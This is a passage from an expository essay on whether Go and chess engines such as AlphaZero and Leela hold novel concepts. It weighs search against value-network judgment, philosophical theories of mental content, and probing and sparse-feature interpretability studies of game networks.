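If the estimate is 0.55 and B's average stays there, the search gives all its next visits to B. B catches up with A's 6,000 visits when the total reaches about 12,000, and the engine plays B if the search stops after that. If time runs out after 9,000 passes, the engine plays A despite B's higher average, because A still has twice as many visits.

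A move can also be better than its first estimate. Suppose B is really worth 0.60 because of a tactic several moves later, but the value network misses it and rates the position at 0.48. The search has to visit B repeatedly to find the tactic, and it makes its second visit only after about 183,000 passes. If it does find the tactic, calculation explains most of the choice, because it has corrected both the prior and the first estimate. When the first estimate is 0.55, the search mostly confirms the value network's estimate.

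### What the search needs from the value network

The main objection to the calculation view is that a search needs some way to judge the positions where it stops. The rules determine every number in a tablebase, which works backwards from checkmate, but a search in Go works forwards and usually stops long before the end of the game. In the example above, the engine plays B if the value network rates the resulting positions at 0.55, but not if it rates them at 0.45. Calculation explains how the engine combined thousands of such estimates to choose a move, but it doesn't explain the estimates.

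The stone AlphaGo played at move 37 proved useful a hundred moves later, which Hassabis credits to the program's "incredible foresight." AlphaGo can't have calculated that far with any thoroughness, because even two sensible choices at each turn give about 10³⁰ ways to play the next hundred moves. If the stone's later usefulness had anything to do with AlphaGo's choice, the value network must have rated positions with such a stone highly long before the search could reach the point where it became useful.

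AlphaGo also judged positions by playing fast simulated games to the end and scoring them by the rules. It averaged the results with the value network's estimate. The simulated games still required judgment, because something had to choose the moves, and if it chose badly, the results would be a poor guide to how strong players would finish the game. AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero used no simulated games and judged positions with the network alone.

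The history of computer Go also suggests that search needs good judgment. Plaat recalls that Monte Carlo tree search made Go programs much stronger when it appeared in 2006, but that they didn't beat the world's best players until ten years later, with the addition of neural networks. Hardware also improved over that period, so the networks may not account for all of the gain.

This objection shows that calculation can't be the whole explanation, but not that the engines have new concepts. The value network might judge positions by familiar features, as Deep Blue's hand-written evaluation did, and Deep Blue still astonished Kasparov. We still need to know what the value network represents.

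To test how much calculation explains, researchers could show masters the positions in which the engine's main lines end, without telling them the engine's estimates. If the masters judge those positions to be good, perhaps because a large enemy group is plainly dead, then the surprise came from the length of the calculation. If they can't tell these positions apart from others that the engine rates much lower, then calculation leaves unexplained why the engine prefers them. The masters would have to look at many positions for each move, because the search averages over thousands of them and the choice may not have depended on any single line.

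## Whether engines have definite content at all

Explanations that attribute surprising play to new concepts or new weights assume that there is a fact about what an engine's network represents. There may be no such fact, or none definite enough to decide between the explanations. Daniel Dennett (1978), in *Brainstorms*, illustrates the problem with a remark he heard from the designer of a chess program, who complained that a rival program "thinks it should get its queen out early." The remark was useful because an opponent who knew it could usually count on chasing the queen around the board. But nothing in the program amounted to a rule about bringing the queen out.

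If a program's evaluation adds a little to a position's score for every square the program's pieces attack, the program will tend to bring its queen out early, because the queen attacks more squares than any other piece once it leaves the back row.

### The pattern an interpreter finds useful

Dennett was arguing against Jerry Fodor, who held that believing something means having a sentence in one's head, written in an inner code, a "language of thought". Dennett replied that people believe far more than they have ever consciously thought. Most adults have long believed that zebras in the wild don't wear overcoats, but hardly any have ever had the thought.

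Dennett holds that beliefs and goals belong to a pattern in what a system does. Someone playing against a chess program could in principle predict its moves by studying its code. In practice it is easier to assume that the program is trying to win and knows where the pieces are, and then work out what it would be sensible for it to do. Dennett calls this taking the intentional stance. A program has beliefs and goals only in relation to someone who predicts it by taking this stance. They are still not a matter of taste, because anyone who thought the rival program preferred to leave its queen on its starting square would predict its moves badly.

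Dennett imagines two robots, Ruth and Sally, whose programs differ internally but would produce the same behavior in any circumstances. He says that if Ruth believes something, so does Sally. By this standard, surprising play could itself amount to having new content, as well as being evidence of it. If the best way to predict AlphaGo Zero required a term that Go players lacked, playing that way would be all it took to have the new content, whatever researchers found in the network.

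It is less clear how real such content would be. In *Is Intentional Ascription Intrinsically Normative?*, Fodor and Lepore quote Dennett's summary of a consensus he saw emerging among philosophers, that "strictly speaking, ontologically speaking, there are no such things as beliefs", although in practice we can't do without the word "belief". Eklund points out that we can similarly explain away the appearance of content in AI systems by saying it is merely convenient to treat them as if they had it.

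Dennett allows that parts of a system can have content. He calls content "a function of function", meaning that an inner state represents something because of the job it does in the system. But if two descriptions of that job were equally good at predicting and explaining what the system does, there seems to be no further fact, on his view, about which is right.

### Engines that don't care whether the pieces are in order

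Some philosophers think an engine's states mean something only to the people who use it, as a scoresheet means something only to people who can read chess notation. The best-known argument for this is John Searle's 1980 Chinese room thought experiment, in which a person who knows no Chinese follows written rules for responding to Chinese characters with other Chinese characters, and gives sensible answers without understanding them. Searle concludes that running a program isn't enough for understanding.

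John Haugeland (2013) reaches a similar conclusion by considering what it takes to play chess. He asks readers to imagine that nobody had written down the rules and that players simply did what one does when playing chess. Many of these customs would involve the king, such as how it moves and what a player must do when it is in check. He calls something that figures in many connected norms a role. He thinks that the norms and roles of chess all depend on one another, and that a piece of wood is a king only because players treat it as one.

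Jackman, in *Conventionalism, Objectivity and Constitution*, explains that Haugeland bases thought about objects on two recognition skills. In chess, one is recognising a knight or a fork, and the other is telling whether what happens on the board conforms to the rules. Haugeland adds that players must care whether the rules are followed. If a bishop turns up on a square of the wrong colour, a player looks again, objects or calls the arbiter. A value network would instead output a prediction for a board with no white king, just as it would for any other board. A programmer could add a check that rejects such boards, but then the programmer would be the one who cared about the rules.

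If Haugeland is right, engines have no concepts, new or familiar, and the only concepts involved are those of the people who built or watched them. But his requirement may be too strict. A bird that flees from a harmless shadow has made a mistake, even though it has no commitment to any standards, so a state can apparently be inaccurate in something that doesn't care about accuracy. Dennett makes another point that applies to Searle as well. An account of how intelligence works has to explain it in terms of parts that aren't intelligent, so finding only unintelligent parts in a system doesn't prove that the system lacks intelligence.

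Jackman objects that Haugeland ranks the two kinds of skill unequally and so makes our relation to the world too much a matter of convention. This is a serious objection to a general theory of thought, but it matters less for chess, where convention does settle what a king is.

### One direction and three candidate contents

Other theories make content a fact about the system itself, whoever interprets it, and they are easiest to compare on a single case. A direction in a middle layer of a value network like AlphaZero's is a particular weighted sum of that layer's activations, and it is active when the sum is high. Imagine a direction that is active mostly when the king of the player to move is exposed. (Researchers look for such directions in real networks with probes, simple models trained to read a property off the activations.) The direction might represent any of three things:

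- the king is in danger
- positions like this were lost in self-play
- the expected result is low

These usually go together, but some positions separate them:

| Position of the player to move | King in danger | Lost in self-play | Expected result low |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The king is exposed, but the player's own attack arrives first | yes | no | no |
| The king is safe, but the player is a rook down | no | yes | yes |
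| The king has no pawns around it, but the opponent has too few pieces left to attack it, and only early versions of the engine lost such positions | no | yes | no |

Activation in the last of these positions would be an error if the direction means that the king is in danger or that the expected result is low, but not if it means that such positions were lost in self-play.

#### Correlation

The simplest theory is that a state represents whatever it correlates with best. Suppose that the direction is active in 100 of 1,000 positions from self-play. The king is in danger in 110 positions, including 90 of those where the direction is active. The expected result is low in 400, including 75 of those where the direction is active. Danger is the better match, because it is present in more of the positions where the direction is active. The direction is also active in 82 per cent of the dangerous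 positions, but in only 19 per cent of those with a low expected result. Past losses would give figures close to those for low expected results, so on this sample the theory implies that the direction means "the king is in danger".

Suppose the other 10 positions in which the direction is active are all endgames in which the king has no pawns around it but is safe, and the sample contains no other such endgames. The direction then correlates better with "the king is in danger, or it is bare but safe in an endgame" than with "the king is in danger". If the direction represents the longer property, it is never active by mistake. One can nearly always construct a property that covers the apparent mistakes, so on a pure correlation theory almost nothing counts as misrepresentation. The property that correlates best could also change if the sample came from beginners' games instead of self-play.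 Even a network with random weights has directions that correlate with something.

#### Function acquired in training

Teleosemantics, a theory developed by Ruth Millikan and others, explains error by appealing to function. A heart has the function of pumping blood even when it fails to, because natural selection favoured hearts for pumping blood. In the same way, a state can have the function of indicating danger and still be active when there is none. In a network, training takes the place of natural selection.

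It is hard to say what function training gave the direction. The later layers use it to lower the prediction, which made the prediction more accurate when the result did turn out worse, so the direction may represent a low expected result. But it helped by responding to endangered kings, so it may represent danger instead. Frogs snap at small dark moving things because these are usually flies, and philosophers disagree in the same way about whether a frog's visual system represents flies, food or small dark moving things.

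The interpretation that the direction represents a low expected result also needs correcting. Many directions contribute to the prediction, so one of them can lower it while the total stays high. When the player with the exposed king has the faster attack, the direction might be active while the network correctly predicts a win for that player. Calling the direction's activity an error would be odd, so a better interpretation is that it represents the expected result as worse than it would otherwise be.

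The direction doesn't mean "positions like this were lost in self-play" on either reading. Past losses explain how the direction got its function, but the function concerns the position on the board. Likewise, a heart doesn't have the function of recording what earlier hearts did. Content about past losses would suit a network that had memorised its training games, as an early version of AlphaGo's value network did.

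Because function depends on history, an exact copy without that history would have no content. Eklund discusses Donald Davidson's Swampman, a creature that forms by chance and is identical to a human, molecule for molecule. The equivalent engine would be a network whose random starting weights happened to match AlphaZero's final ones. It would find the same surprising moves, but on this theory none of its states would represent anything. Eklund says that theories requiring an evolutionary history deny content to Swampman's thoughts, which is arguably an unwanted consequence.

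#### Role in inference

According to inferential-role theories, a state's content depends on what leads to it and what it leads to. A player who thinks their king is in danger looks for defenders and welcomes an exchange of queens. If enemy pieces near the king activate the direction, and it then raises the priors of defensive moves and queen exchanges, it has much of the role of "the king is in danger". If it only lowers the predicted result, its role is closer to "the expected result is low". To mean that such positions were lost in self-play, it would need connections to states about earlier games, and AlphaZero's network has no obvious use for such states. *Emergence of Concepts in DNNs?* (Räz, 2022) presents evidence that deep neural networks can represent non-trivial inferential relations between concepts, so a direction may well have a rich role of this kind.

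Role theories have trouble defining misrepresentation. If the direction lowers the prediction far more than the danger warrants, AlphaZero might be misrepresenting the danger or accurately representing something slightly different. On a strict theory, any change in a state's role changes its content. An engine that gives king safety an unusual weight would then have a different concept of king safety, and nobody could claim that engines weigh familiar concepts differently. To avoid this, a role theory has to treat only some connections as essential to a concept, and it is hard to say which.

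#### Shea's combination

Nicholas Shea argues in *Representation in Cognitive Science* (2018) that, roughly, a state represents a condition if it correlates with that condition and the system's use of the correlation explains its success at a task that evolution or learning has given it. AlphaZero's training gave it the task of winning games. The direction helps because it correlates with danger to the king, and a player who ignores such danger often loses. So on Shea's account, the direction means "the king is in danger", and the network's final output is an estimate of the result because the search uses it as one.

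The direction misrepresents the 10 endgames if AlphaZero did worse in them because it treated their kings as endangered. Of these theories, Shea's seems best suited to engines, because researchers can measure the correlation, alter the direction and see how this affects the engine's results.

### What could fix a machine's content

Cappelen and Dever object to looking for content mainly inside the network. They compare this to searching a dollar bill's molecules and threads for what makes it valuable. The bill's value depends on what people do with it, and a system's content likewise depends partly on its history and surroundings. Philosophers developed this view, called externalism, with people in mind. When someone sees a snake, the experience represents a snake and not just a thin strip of black, red and yellow. An externalist might say this is partly because the human visual system evolved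 among dangerous snakes.

AI systems have no such ancestors. Cappelen and Dever therefore propose removing whatever is peculiar to humans from theories of human content, so that they cover machines too. In the snake example, one might replace evolution with training. But the theory has to keep some detail, because "content depends on some relation to the surroundings" is too vague to be useful. They also list differences between people and AI systems that a theory should account for. For instance, AI systems are designed deliberately by people who have their own concepts, often for a single job such as playing chess. An engine's contents should help explain how it does that job.

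When a theory could be generalised in several ways, Cappelen and Dever prefer the version that would give interpreters the most knowledge. They adapted this from a principle of Timothy Williamson's about the speaker's knowledge. For the direction, their principle seems to favour "the king is in danger", because a player can learn from it why the prediction is low. It also revives part of Dennett's view, since the content now depends partly on what people can learn from it.

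Eklund questions why this should be a principle for choosing between theories of content rather than a general theory of content. A more practical limitation is that Cappelen and Dever apply their proposal to a system's outputs and leave for later the harder case of internal states, such as the direction.

#### Alien metasemantics and the pet rock

In their later paper, Cappelen and Dever consider whether machines might get their content through a process very different from ours, which they call an alien metasemantics. Such a process might still produce familiar content. They suggest that the meaning of GPT-3's sentences might depend on how Common Crawl, a source of its training data, collected text from the web. AlphaZero's content might similarly depend on how its training process selected positions from its games.

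The danger is that almost anything could then have content. In Cappelen and Dever's example, Alex claims that a pet rock is saying that it's snowing. Beth objects that the rock has no beliefs or intentions and takes part in no conventions. Alex replies that rocks get their content differently, from the positions of their quartz crystals.

Cappelen and Dever answer that anyone who proposes an alien metasemantics must explain how the proposed feature could give rise to content. They compare this to explaining a recession. Since a recession is a slowdown in economic growth, creatures without banks or jobs could have one through changes in how they bartered, but not just because they all needed haircuts. Similarly, if a state's content is the condition under which it would be true, then whatever gives it that content must explain why it has that condition and not another, which the position of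 some crystals can't do.

When content is too alien for this test, Cappelen and Dever ask what purpose the content serves. They imagine an AI system that guides the global economy and whose outputs stand for probabilities over strategies in certain games. It would be reasonable to count these probabilities as the outputs' content if that explained why it makes sense to judge the system by how well it guides the economy.

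Chess engines pass this kind of test easily, because we can judge them by whether they win. A theory that based a state's content on where the computer stored it would fail the test. But the test can't distinguish "the king is in danger" from "the expected result is low", since either content would make sense of judging AlphaZero by its results.

### Whether an engine could share a human concept

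Even if the direction represents danger to the king, AlphaZero may not have the concept that chess players have. Butlin (2021), in *Sharing Our Concepts with Machines*, sets two conditions for having a concept. The system must be able to represent what the concept refers to and to combine its representations systematically. For example, if it can represent that White's king is in danger and that Black's queen is trapped, it must also be able to represent that White's queen is trapped and that Black's king is in danger.

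According to Butlin, what a system can represent depends on its function. A chatbot that advises patients has the function of diagnosing them, and representing skin and rashes would help it do that. GPT-3 had the function of continuing text, so Butlin thinks it could represent the word "rash" but not rashes. Using GPT-3 to answer factual questions doesn't change this, because a use affects what a system's states represent only if it helped shape the system. By this reasoning, AlphaZero is better placed to represent kings and attacks than GPT-3 was to represent rashes, because AlphaZero's training depended on what happened in games. Researchers would have to test whether it can combine these representations systematically.

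Butlin also argues that machines which lack our experiences can share our concepts by using our words. Someone who only partly understands a medical term can still use it to think about the condition it names, because the term's content depends on how the whole community uses it. Butlin thinks a chatbot could share the concept of a headache in the same way. AlphaZero uses no words, so it can't acquire concepts like this. If it shares our concept of an endangered king, it must have acquired it by playing.

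Butlin's distinction between a concept and a conception is more useful here. A conception is the body of information that someone connects with a concept. Experts on Leibniz know far more about him than other people do, so they have a different conception of him, but everyone is thinking about the same man. AlphaZero could astonish masters without having any novel content if it had the ordinary concept of an endangered king and a much better conception of which endangered kings survive.

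### New objectives and new uses

On a teleosemantic theory, an engine could acquire novel content just by training on a new objective. KataGo's extra training targets, such as the final score, were familiar to Go players. Suppose someone also trained it to predict how much an hour's search would change its evaluation. The people who chose this target could describe it, but training would also shape states in the middle layers to help predict it. Some of those states might have novel content, even if the search ignored the new output and the engine played exactly as before.

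An inferential-role theory would require the new states to affect other states or the choice of moves in a way that no familiar concept does, so a new target would not be enough. Dennett's view would require a new pattern in the engine's behaviour. On his view, a new use might even change the content without any change to the network. In a later essay, he describes a vending machine built to accept American quarters. Its owners move it to Panama, where the quarter-balboa coin also sets it off. At first the machine is accepting the wrong coins, but once people keep it there because it accepts quarter-balboas, the same inner state correctly indicates those coins. If coaches began to use AlphaZero's direction to choose positions for their pupils, Dennett could say that the direction's content had changed. Butlin would disagree unless the coaches' use also influenced the network's training.

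The inference from surprising play to novel content is stronger on some theories of content than on others. On Dennett's view, the inference is direct if predicting the play requires a new term. On a correlation theory, surprising play adds little evidence, because a network has states that correlate with unnamed properties whether or not it plays surprising moves. On a teleosemantic theory, novel play and novel content can each occur without the other.

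If the direction misclassifies the 10 endgames, AlphaZero has the familiar concept of an endangered king and sometimes misapplies it. If the direction classifies them correctly, it represents a different category, which includes both endangered kings and some that players consider safe. On Shea's theory, researchers could investigate this by suppressing the direction in such endgames and seeing how the engine's results changed. Better results would suggest that the direction had been misclassifying them. Worse results would suggest that the two kinds of position share something that matters for winning, and if strong players couldn't say what it was, the direction might have novel content.

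## Which concepts can be found inside the networks

Before researchers can test whether a direction in a network represents a concept such as danger to the king, they have to find the direction. They usually do this by training a linear probe on labelled positions. With probes, they have found many human concepts in chess and Go engines that never saw a human game. But a probe can only detect concepts that someone has thought to label, so some researchers also break a network's activations into parts without deciding beforehand what the parts should represent.

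### How a linear probe works

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a layer of AlphaZero's network contains mobility, which is roughly the number of squares a side's pieces attack. The researcher runs 100,000 positions through the network and records the layer's activations, while a separate program works out the mobility score of each position. A fitting procedure then chooses weights w and a constant b so that

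w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + b

comes as close as possible to the mobility score, where a₁, a₂ and so on are the activations. The network itself doesn't change. Finally, the researcher tries the formula on new positions and calculates

r² = 1 − (sum of squared errors) / (sum of squared differences from the average score).

Suppose three new positions have scores of −1, 0 and +1, and the probe predicts −0.5, 0 and +0.5. The squared errors add up to 0.5, and the squared differences between the scores and their average add up to 2, so r² is 1 − 0.5/2 = 0.75. A perfect probe gets 1, and a probe that always predicts the average gets 0.

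The position of the pieces determines mobility, so any layer that preserves the position also contains information about mobility in some form. McGrath and colleagues compare this to an image with its pixels scrambled, which has lost no information but is much harder to understand. A probe measures how easy a property is to read from a layer. Researchers keep probes simple because a powerful one could compute mobility from the position.

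McGrath and colleagues used two controls. They trained probes on the network's raw input to check whether the network's calculations had made a concept easier to read. They also trained probes to predict random numbers assigned to the positions, because a probe that could do this could predict anything.

A probe can pass these checks even if the network doesn't use the property. Suppose a layer has one activation for each square of the board, and each is high when the player to move attacks that square. The network may use these activations only to find possible captures. A probe could still predict mobility well by adding up all 64 with equal weight, even though the network never computes that sum.

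The probe may also have found a different property that usually accompanies the labelled one. Researchers can try to separate the two by changing the position, but chess often makes this difficult. McGrath and colleagues give the example of a queen that is open to capture but also shields its own king. Moving the queen to safety would expose the king to check, so if the network's output changed, researchers couldn't tell which of the two changes caused it. They can alter the activations instead, but this may produce a combination of activations that never occurs in normal play, and the later layers may respond to it incoherently.

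### Chess concepts in AlphaZero

McGrath and colleagues probed AlphaZero for 93 concepts from Stockfish 8's hand-written evaluation, many of them versions of the same term for different sides or phases of the game. They added 116 concepts of their own, such as forks, pins and isolated pawns. AlphaZero's network has 20 layers with 16,384 activations each, and the fitting procedure penalised large weights so that each probe used only a small part of a layer. The positions all came from human games and stayed the same throughout, so any change in a probe's score between two stages of training reflected a change in the network.

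The researchers plotted how readable each concept was by layer and training step, and called the results "what-when-where plots". Stockfish's total score for a position was barely readable early in training. Its readability began to improve substantially after 16,000 of the million training steps, and by 64,000 steps r² was above 0.75 from the tenth layer. Many other concepts started becoming more readable at around 32,000 steps. A second training run gave very similar plots.

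Some concepts became easier to read in successive layers of the network. Each layer combines information only from neighbouring squares, so the network needs several layers to detect that a bishop attacks a queen on the far side of the board. An opponent's threat to mate in one move became steadily easier to read throughout the network, and McGrath and colleagues take this as evidence that the network looks ahead a little.

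The probes did badly on some concepts, especially those involving pawns. One was the number of a player's pawns on the same colour of square as their bishop. Human players learn early that such pawns get in the bishop's way, so it would be surprising if AlphaZero didn't use this concept. A low score doesn't show that the network lacks it, because there are usually more pawns than any other kind of piece, and a probe that can use only a few activations may be unable to count them all.

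In the published version of their paper, McGrath and colleagues report "many strong correspondences" between human concepts and AlphaZero's representations. Although AlphaZero learned only from self-play, much of what chess teachers talk about is evidently easy to read from its network, so familiar concepts are available to explain even its surprising moves.

### Labels that mislead

A probe's mistakes can also be informative. McGrath and colleagues looked at the positions where their probe for Stockfish's total score made its largest errors. In 12 of these, the probe gave White a much higher score than Stockfish's evaluation did, and in all 12 White could capture Black's queen.

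The pattern comes from a difference in how the two engines search. Stockfish plays out captures before it applies its evaluation, so the evaluation can ignore a queen that is about to be captured. AlphaZero's search may stop halfway through an exchange of queens, so its network has to take the capture into account. The probe had apparently picked up AlphaZero's own assessment, which was similar to Stockfish's but not the same, rather than noise or an alien way of judging positions. The researchers found the pattern in the first combination of concept, layer and training step they examined, so they hadn't searched through many to find it.

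A well-known example of a misleading label comes from the board game Othello, in which one player places black discs and the other white. Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network to predict legal moves from a list of the moves so far, then used linear probes to test whether it tracked which squares held black discs and which held white ones. The probes worked poorly. Neel Nanda and colleagues later changed the labels to "mine", for discs of the player to move, and "yours", for the opponent's, and linear probes worked well. Predicting legal moves is the same task whichever colour is to move, so it makes sense for the network to represent whose disc is on a square rather than its colour.

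The network distinguished the current player's pieces from the opponent's, a familiar distinction that the researchers hadn't thought of. Someone who had tried only the labels "black" and "white" might have concluded that the network represented the board in a form no human would recognise. AlphaZero's designers built the same distinction into its input, which always presents the board from the side of the player to move, and McGrath and colleagues labelled their concepts accordingly. But other features may have equally simple labels that nobody has tried yet.

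### Whether AlphaZero learned chess as people did

McGrath and colleagues compared how openings developed during AlphaZero's training and over the history of human chess, and found that they developed in opposite directions. If the game itself dictated which concepts a strong player needs and in what order, AlphaZero's training might have repeated the human history.

The variety of White's first moves can be measured by entropy, which is zero if every game starts the same way and 4.32 bits if all 20 legal moves are equally common. Recorded human games from 1400 to 1800 have an entropy of only 0.33 bits, because nearly all began with the king's pawn moving two squares. By the end of the twentieth century, the entropy of top players' first moves had risen to 1.87 bits. AlphaZero's policy network began by giving all 20 moves equal probability and ended with entropies between 2.76 and 3.02 bits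 in three training runs. Human first moves therefore became more varied over time, while AlphaZero's became less varied as training made bad moves less likely. The final figures are less comparable than the trends, since AlphaZero's training games included deliberate randomness.

AlphaZero also learned its openings quickly. Between 25,000 and 60,000 training steps, the combined prior probability it gave to four standard replies to the king's pawn opening rose from 20 to 80 per cent. This happened just after it had learned roughly what the pieces were worth, when a good opening could start to affect the result.

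AlphaZero's preferences in the Ruy Lopez suggest that luck plays a part in which moves a network favours. In this centuries-old opening, White attacks a knight with a bishop on the third move, and Black can reply with the traditional pawn move a6 or the Berlin defence. Human players long considered the Berlin slightly worse, but the former world champion Vladimir Kramnik made it fashionable. McGrath and colleagues, who included Kramnik, trained AlphaZero four times from different random starting weights. Two of the resulting networks gave the Berlin a prior of about 90 per cent, and the other two gave a similar prior to a6, although the moves are about equally good in theory. If all the networks had favoured the Berlin, commentators might have mistaken that preference for an insight that human players had taken centuries to reach.

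Kramnik also studied games between early versions of AlphaZero, without seeing the researchers' measurements. He thought that the version at 16,000 training steps had only a crude idea of material, that the 64,000-step version understood king safety better than the 32,000-step one, and that the 128,000-step version was much better at telling which attacks would succeed. These judgments fit the order in which material and king safety began to predict the value network's output. A strong player could explain AlphaZero's early progress in ordinary chess terms. But Kramnik's comparison covered only the first eighth of training, and any unfamiliar concepts might have developed later.

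### Go terms in players' comments

Many Go concepts are harder to label, because nobody has written a reliable program for detecting influence or good shape. Tomlin, He and Klein (2022), in *Understanding Game-Playing Agents with Natural Language Annotations*, took their labels from human comments instead. They collected about 10,000 games that volunteers had reviewed for a teaching website. The games played on full-sized boards had about 458,000 comments. They then trained a probe to predict from a network's activations whether the comment on a position contained a particular Go term.

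The researchers tested two networks. One had learned to imitate human moves and played at the level of a good amateur. The other, ELF OpenGo, was trained by reinforcement learning, much like AlphaGo Zero. They scored each probe by the probability that it would rank a random position whose comment contained the term above a random position whose comment did not. Guessing would score 0.5.

"Pincer", an attack on a stone that has approached a corner, scored 0.91 in both networks. "Ko", a repeating sequence of captures, scored 0.80 in the imitation network and 0.86 in ELF OpenGo. "Cut" scored about 0.65, although cuts are among the first things a beginner learns. The low scores are partly due to the labels, because reviewers often don't mention what both players can see. When Tomlin and colleagues wrote programs to detect cuts, eyes, ladders and walls directly on the board, the average score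 was 0.96 for one network and 0.98 for the other.

Go terms were much easier to predict than the ordinary words the researchers included as controls. But one control word, "opponents", scored 0.85 and 0.89, higher than most of the Go terms. The networks surely had no concept of the word "opponents", so the probes must have detected some feature of the positions where reviewers tended to use it. The same could be true of some Go terms.

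The two networks' scores had a correlation of 0.97. A term that was easy to read in one network was nearly always easy to read in the other, and ELF OpenGo's advantage was usually small, even though it is a far stronger player. So having readable versions of these concepts doesn't explain the difference in strength. ELF OpenGo may apply the same concepts more accurately, or it may have others that reviewers never mention. The labels are too noisy to show which is true.

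Tomlin and colleagues do not claim that the networks use the concepts. They cite a study by Jessica Forde and colleagues that went further. It combined probes of an AlphaZero-style engine for the board game Hex with tests of how the engine played in positions that called for a particular concept.

### Whether human concepts fade in the later layers

Some human concepts are easier to detect earlier in a network than at its end. In the fully trained AlphaZero, the probes' scores for threats and the balance of material peaked in an early layer and then dropped sharply. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) found a similar decline and drew the bold conclusion that early layers represent chess much as people do, while deeper layers "drift toward alien representations".

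Researchers probed four layers of an 18-layer chess network for six concepts, including knight outposts and control of the centre. The network plays at grandmaster level without any search. It is a transformer, a design best known from language models, in which each part of the input can draw on information from every other part. In ordinary chess, the probes' accuracy was mostly between 70 and 85 per cent in layers 2 and 5 and fell smoothly to between 50 and 65 per cent by layer 15.

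They also used positions from Chess960, a variant that shuffles the back-row pieces at the start so that players can't rely on memorised openings. On these positions, the accuracy of probes trained on ordinary chess fell sharply in the early layers and then levelled off at a lower figure. Probes trained only on Chess960 gave erratic results from layer to layer.

The decline is probably real, since Lomasov and colleagues found it with three kinds of probe, but "alien" is their interpretation. A more ordinary one is that the network's last layers have to produce a move, and once earlier layers have used control of the centre to assess the options, that information may no longer be needed in a readable form. McGrath and colleagues interpret their own result this way, though they add that the information might still be present in a form a linear probe can't read.

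Tomlin and colleagues found the opposite in Go. Simple patterns such as walls were most readable in early layers, but terms from reviewers' comments were most readable in later ones. The studies differ in game, network and labels, so they don't strictly contradict each other, but together they give little support to the idea that later layers are generally further from human concepts.

The small number of positions may also explain the erratic Chess960 results. Lomasov and colleagues had only 240 Chess960 positions, 40 for each concept, and training a probe means fitting weights for hundreds or thousands of activations.

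### Features that nobody labelled

A high probe score shows how much of a human concept can be read from a network, but it doesn't show how much of the network human concepts can explain. Each of McGrath and colleagues' 209 probes finds a single direction in a layer with 16,384 dimensions. The other dimensions may contain very little or most of what makes AlphaZero strong. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* objects to studying the engine's games by hand because this method keeps to human concepts, and the objection applies equally to probes.

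McGrath and colleagues compressed the activations of each layer into 36 recurring patterns, without using any labels. Some were easy to recognise. One, in the third layer, showed how many of the opponent's pieces could move to each square, which is useful for working out exchanges. But most of the patterns in the later layers remained unexplained.

Later researchers have used a finer method. They train a substitute for part of a layer. The substitute produces nearly the same output, but builds it from a large set of features, only a few of which are active at once. The researchers then try to identify what the positions that activate a feature most strongly have in common. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (Lin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) applies this method to an entire Leela network. The network has 15 layers with two main parts each, and the researchers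 gave each part 16,384 features, for a total of nearly half a million.

Three chess players rated samples of these features from 1 to 5 for consistency, meaning whether a feature seemed to respond to the same thing each time. The two kinds of feature averaged 4.15 and 3.73, while the network's individual neurons averaged 2.05. The players also rated the features' complexity, which averaged 2.25 and 2.54 for the two kinds. So the method finds parts of the network that people can recognise, but most of what they recognise is fairly simple.

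Lin and colleagues also wrote explicit rules for 21 features and tested them for precision and recall. Precision is the share of a feature's activations that fit its rule, and recall is the share of squares fitting the rule that activate the feature.

| Rule for the square where the feature is active | Precision | Recall |
| --- | --- | --- |
| It holds an opposing knight | 100% | 100% |
| It holds an opposing piece that a pawn can capture | 97.0% | 86.6% |
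| The player's queen or rook could give check from it | 64.5% | 75.2% |
| It is involved in a check that costs a rook or queen | 71.5% | 11.6% |
| It is the same colour as the square of the player's own king | 100% | 8.6% |

The last row shows that a good description can leave most of a feature unexplained. Half the squares on the board are the same colour as the king's square, so a precision of 100 per cent can't be chance. But the feature is active on fewer than one in eleven of those squares, and the rule doesn't explain why it is active on those. Lin and colleagues suggest that low recall often means the network makes finer distinctions than their rules do. These may be familiar distinctions that they left out of the rule, or ones that no player makes.

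The researchers chose these features because they could interpret them, so the table does not show how many of the half a million have a clear meaning. Monroe and colleagues provide a fairer sample. They applied a similar method to two layers of MAIA-3, a network trained to predict the moves of human players, and tried to describe the first features on an arbitrary list. They could make sense of 31 of the 38 features they describe, including an enemy knight pinned by a bishop and a king in danger of mate on the back row. They call six others "not interpretable" and one "not fully interpretable". However, they chose layers that seemed especially easy to interpret. They also based their descriptions on each feature's strongest activations and, unlike Lin and colleagues, did not test them.

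#### An ordinary move with a strange cause

This method lets researchers switch a feature on or off and see whether the move changes, which probes do not. Lin and colleagues examined a position in which White could checkmate immediately by capturing the h7 pawn with the queen. Without search, Leela's policy network gave this move a probability of 28.8 per cent, less than the 35.8 per cent it gave to a pawn capture.

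One feature marks squares that an opposing rook defends along its row. It was correctly active on g7 but not on h7. When the researchers copied its activation to h7, as though the rook defended that square too, the probability of the mating move fell to 9.3 per cent. This is much better evidence than a probe could give, because changing the feature affected the move as one would expect from its description.

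In another experiment, White had a pawn on g2 that seemed to have nothing to do with the checkmate. When Lin and colleagues switched off, only on g2, the feature that marks the player's own pawns, the probability of the mating move rose to 90.6 per cent. Taking the pawn off the board had almost the same effect. They trace this partly to features related to whether White's queen was protected, and conclude that the network was overvaluing defence. Similarly, Sandmann and colleagues found that later layers of a Leela network replaced winning sacrifices with safer moves.

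Checkmate in one is an ordinary move, yet the network's preference for it depended on a pawn that a human player would have ignored. An engine can therefore reach a familiar move in an unfamiliar way. People understand all the features involved, which were a pawn, a rook's defence and a protected queen. Only the network's combination of them was unfamiliar, and in this case it was a weakness. This example is a single position that the researchers chose as an illustration.

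### What an unexplained feature could be

An unexplained feature may be a mixture of several concepts. Monroe and colleagues describe one feature that responds to "either a rook in the corner or a center pawn movement option", and another that responds to either queenside castling or a particular tension between two pawns. They could recognise these mixtures because each has only two parts. If a feature had five parts, the positions that activated it might seem to have nothing in common. Dividing the network into more features might then separate the parts, and each might be a familiar concept.

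It may also be an artefact of the method. The substitutes that Lin and colleagues trained don't reproduce the original network exactly, so some features may exist only in the substitutes. In the layers where they do worst, the substitutes account for only a little over 60 per cent of the variation in the output, and they are especially likely to miss content that is hard to build from a small number of features. Even if a researcher found a clear description for every feature, the network could still have unfamiliar concepts.

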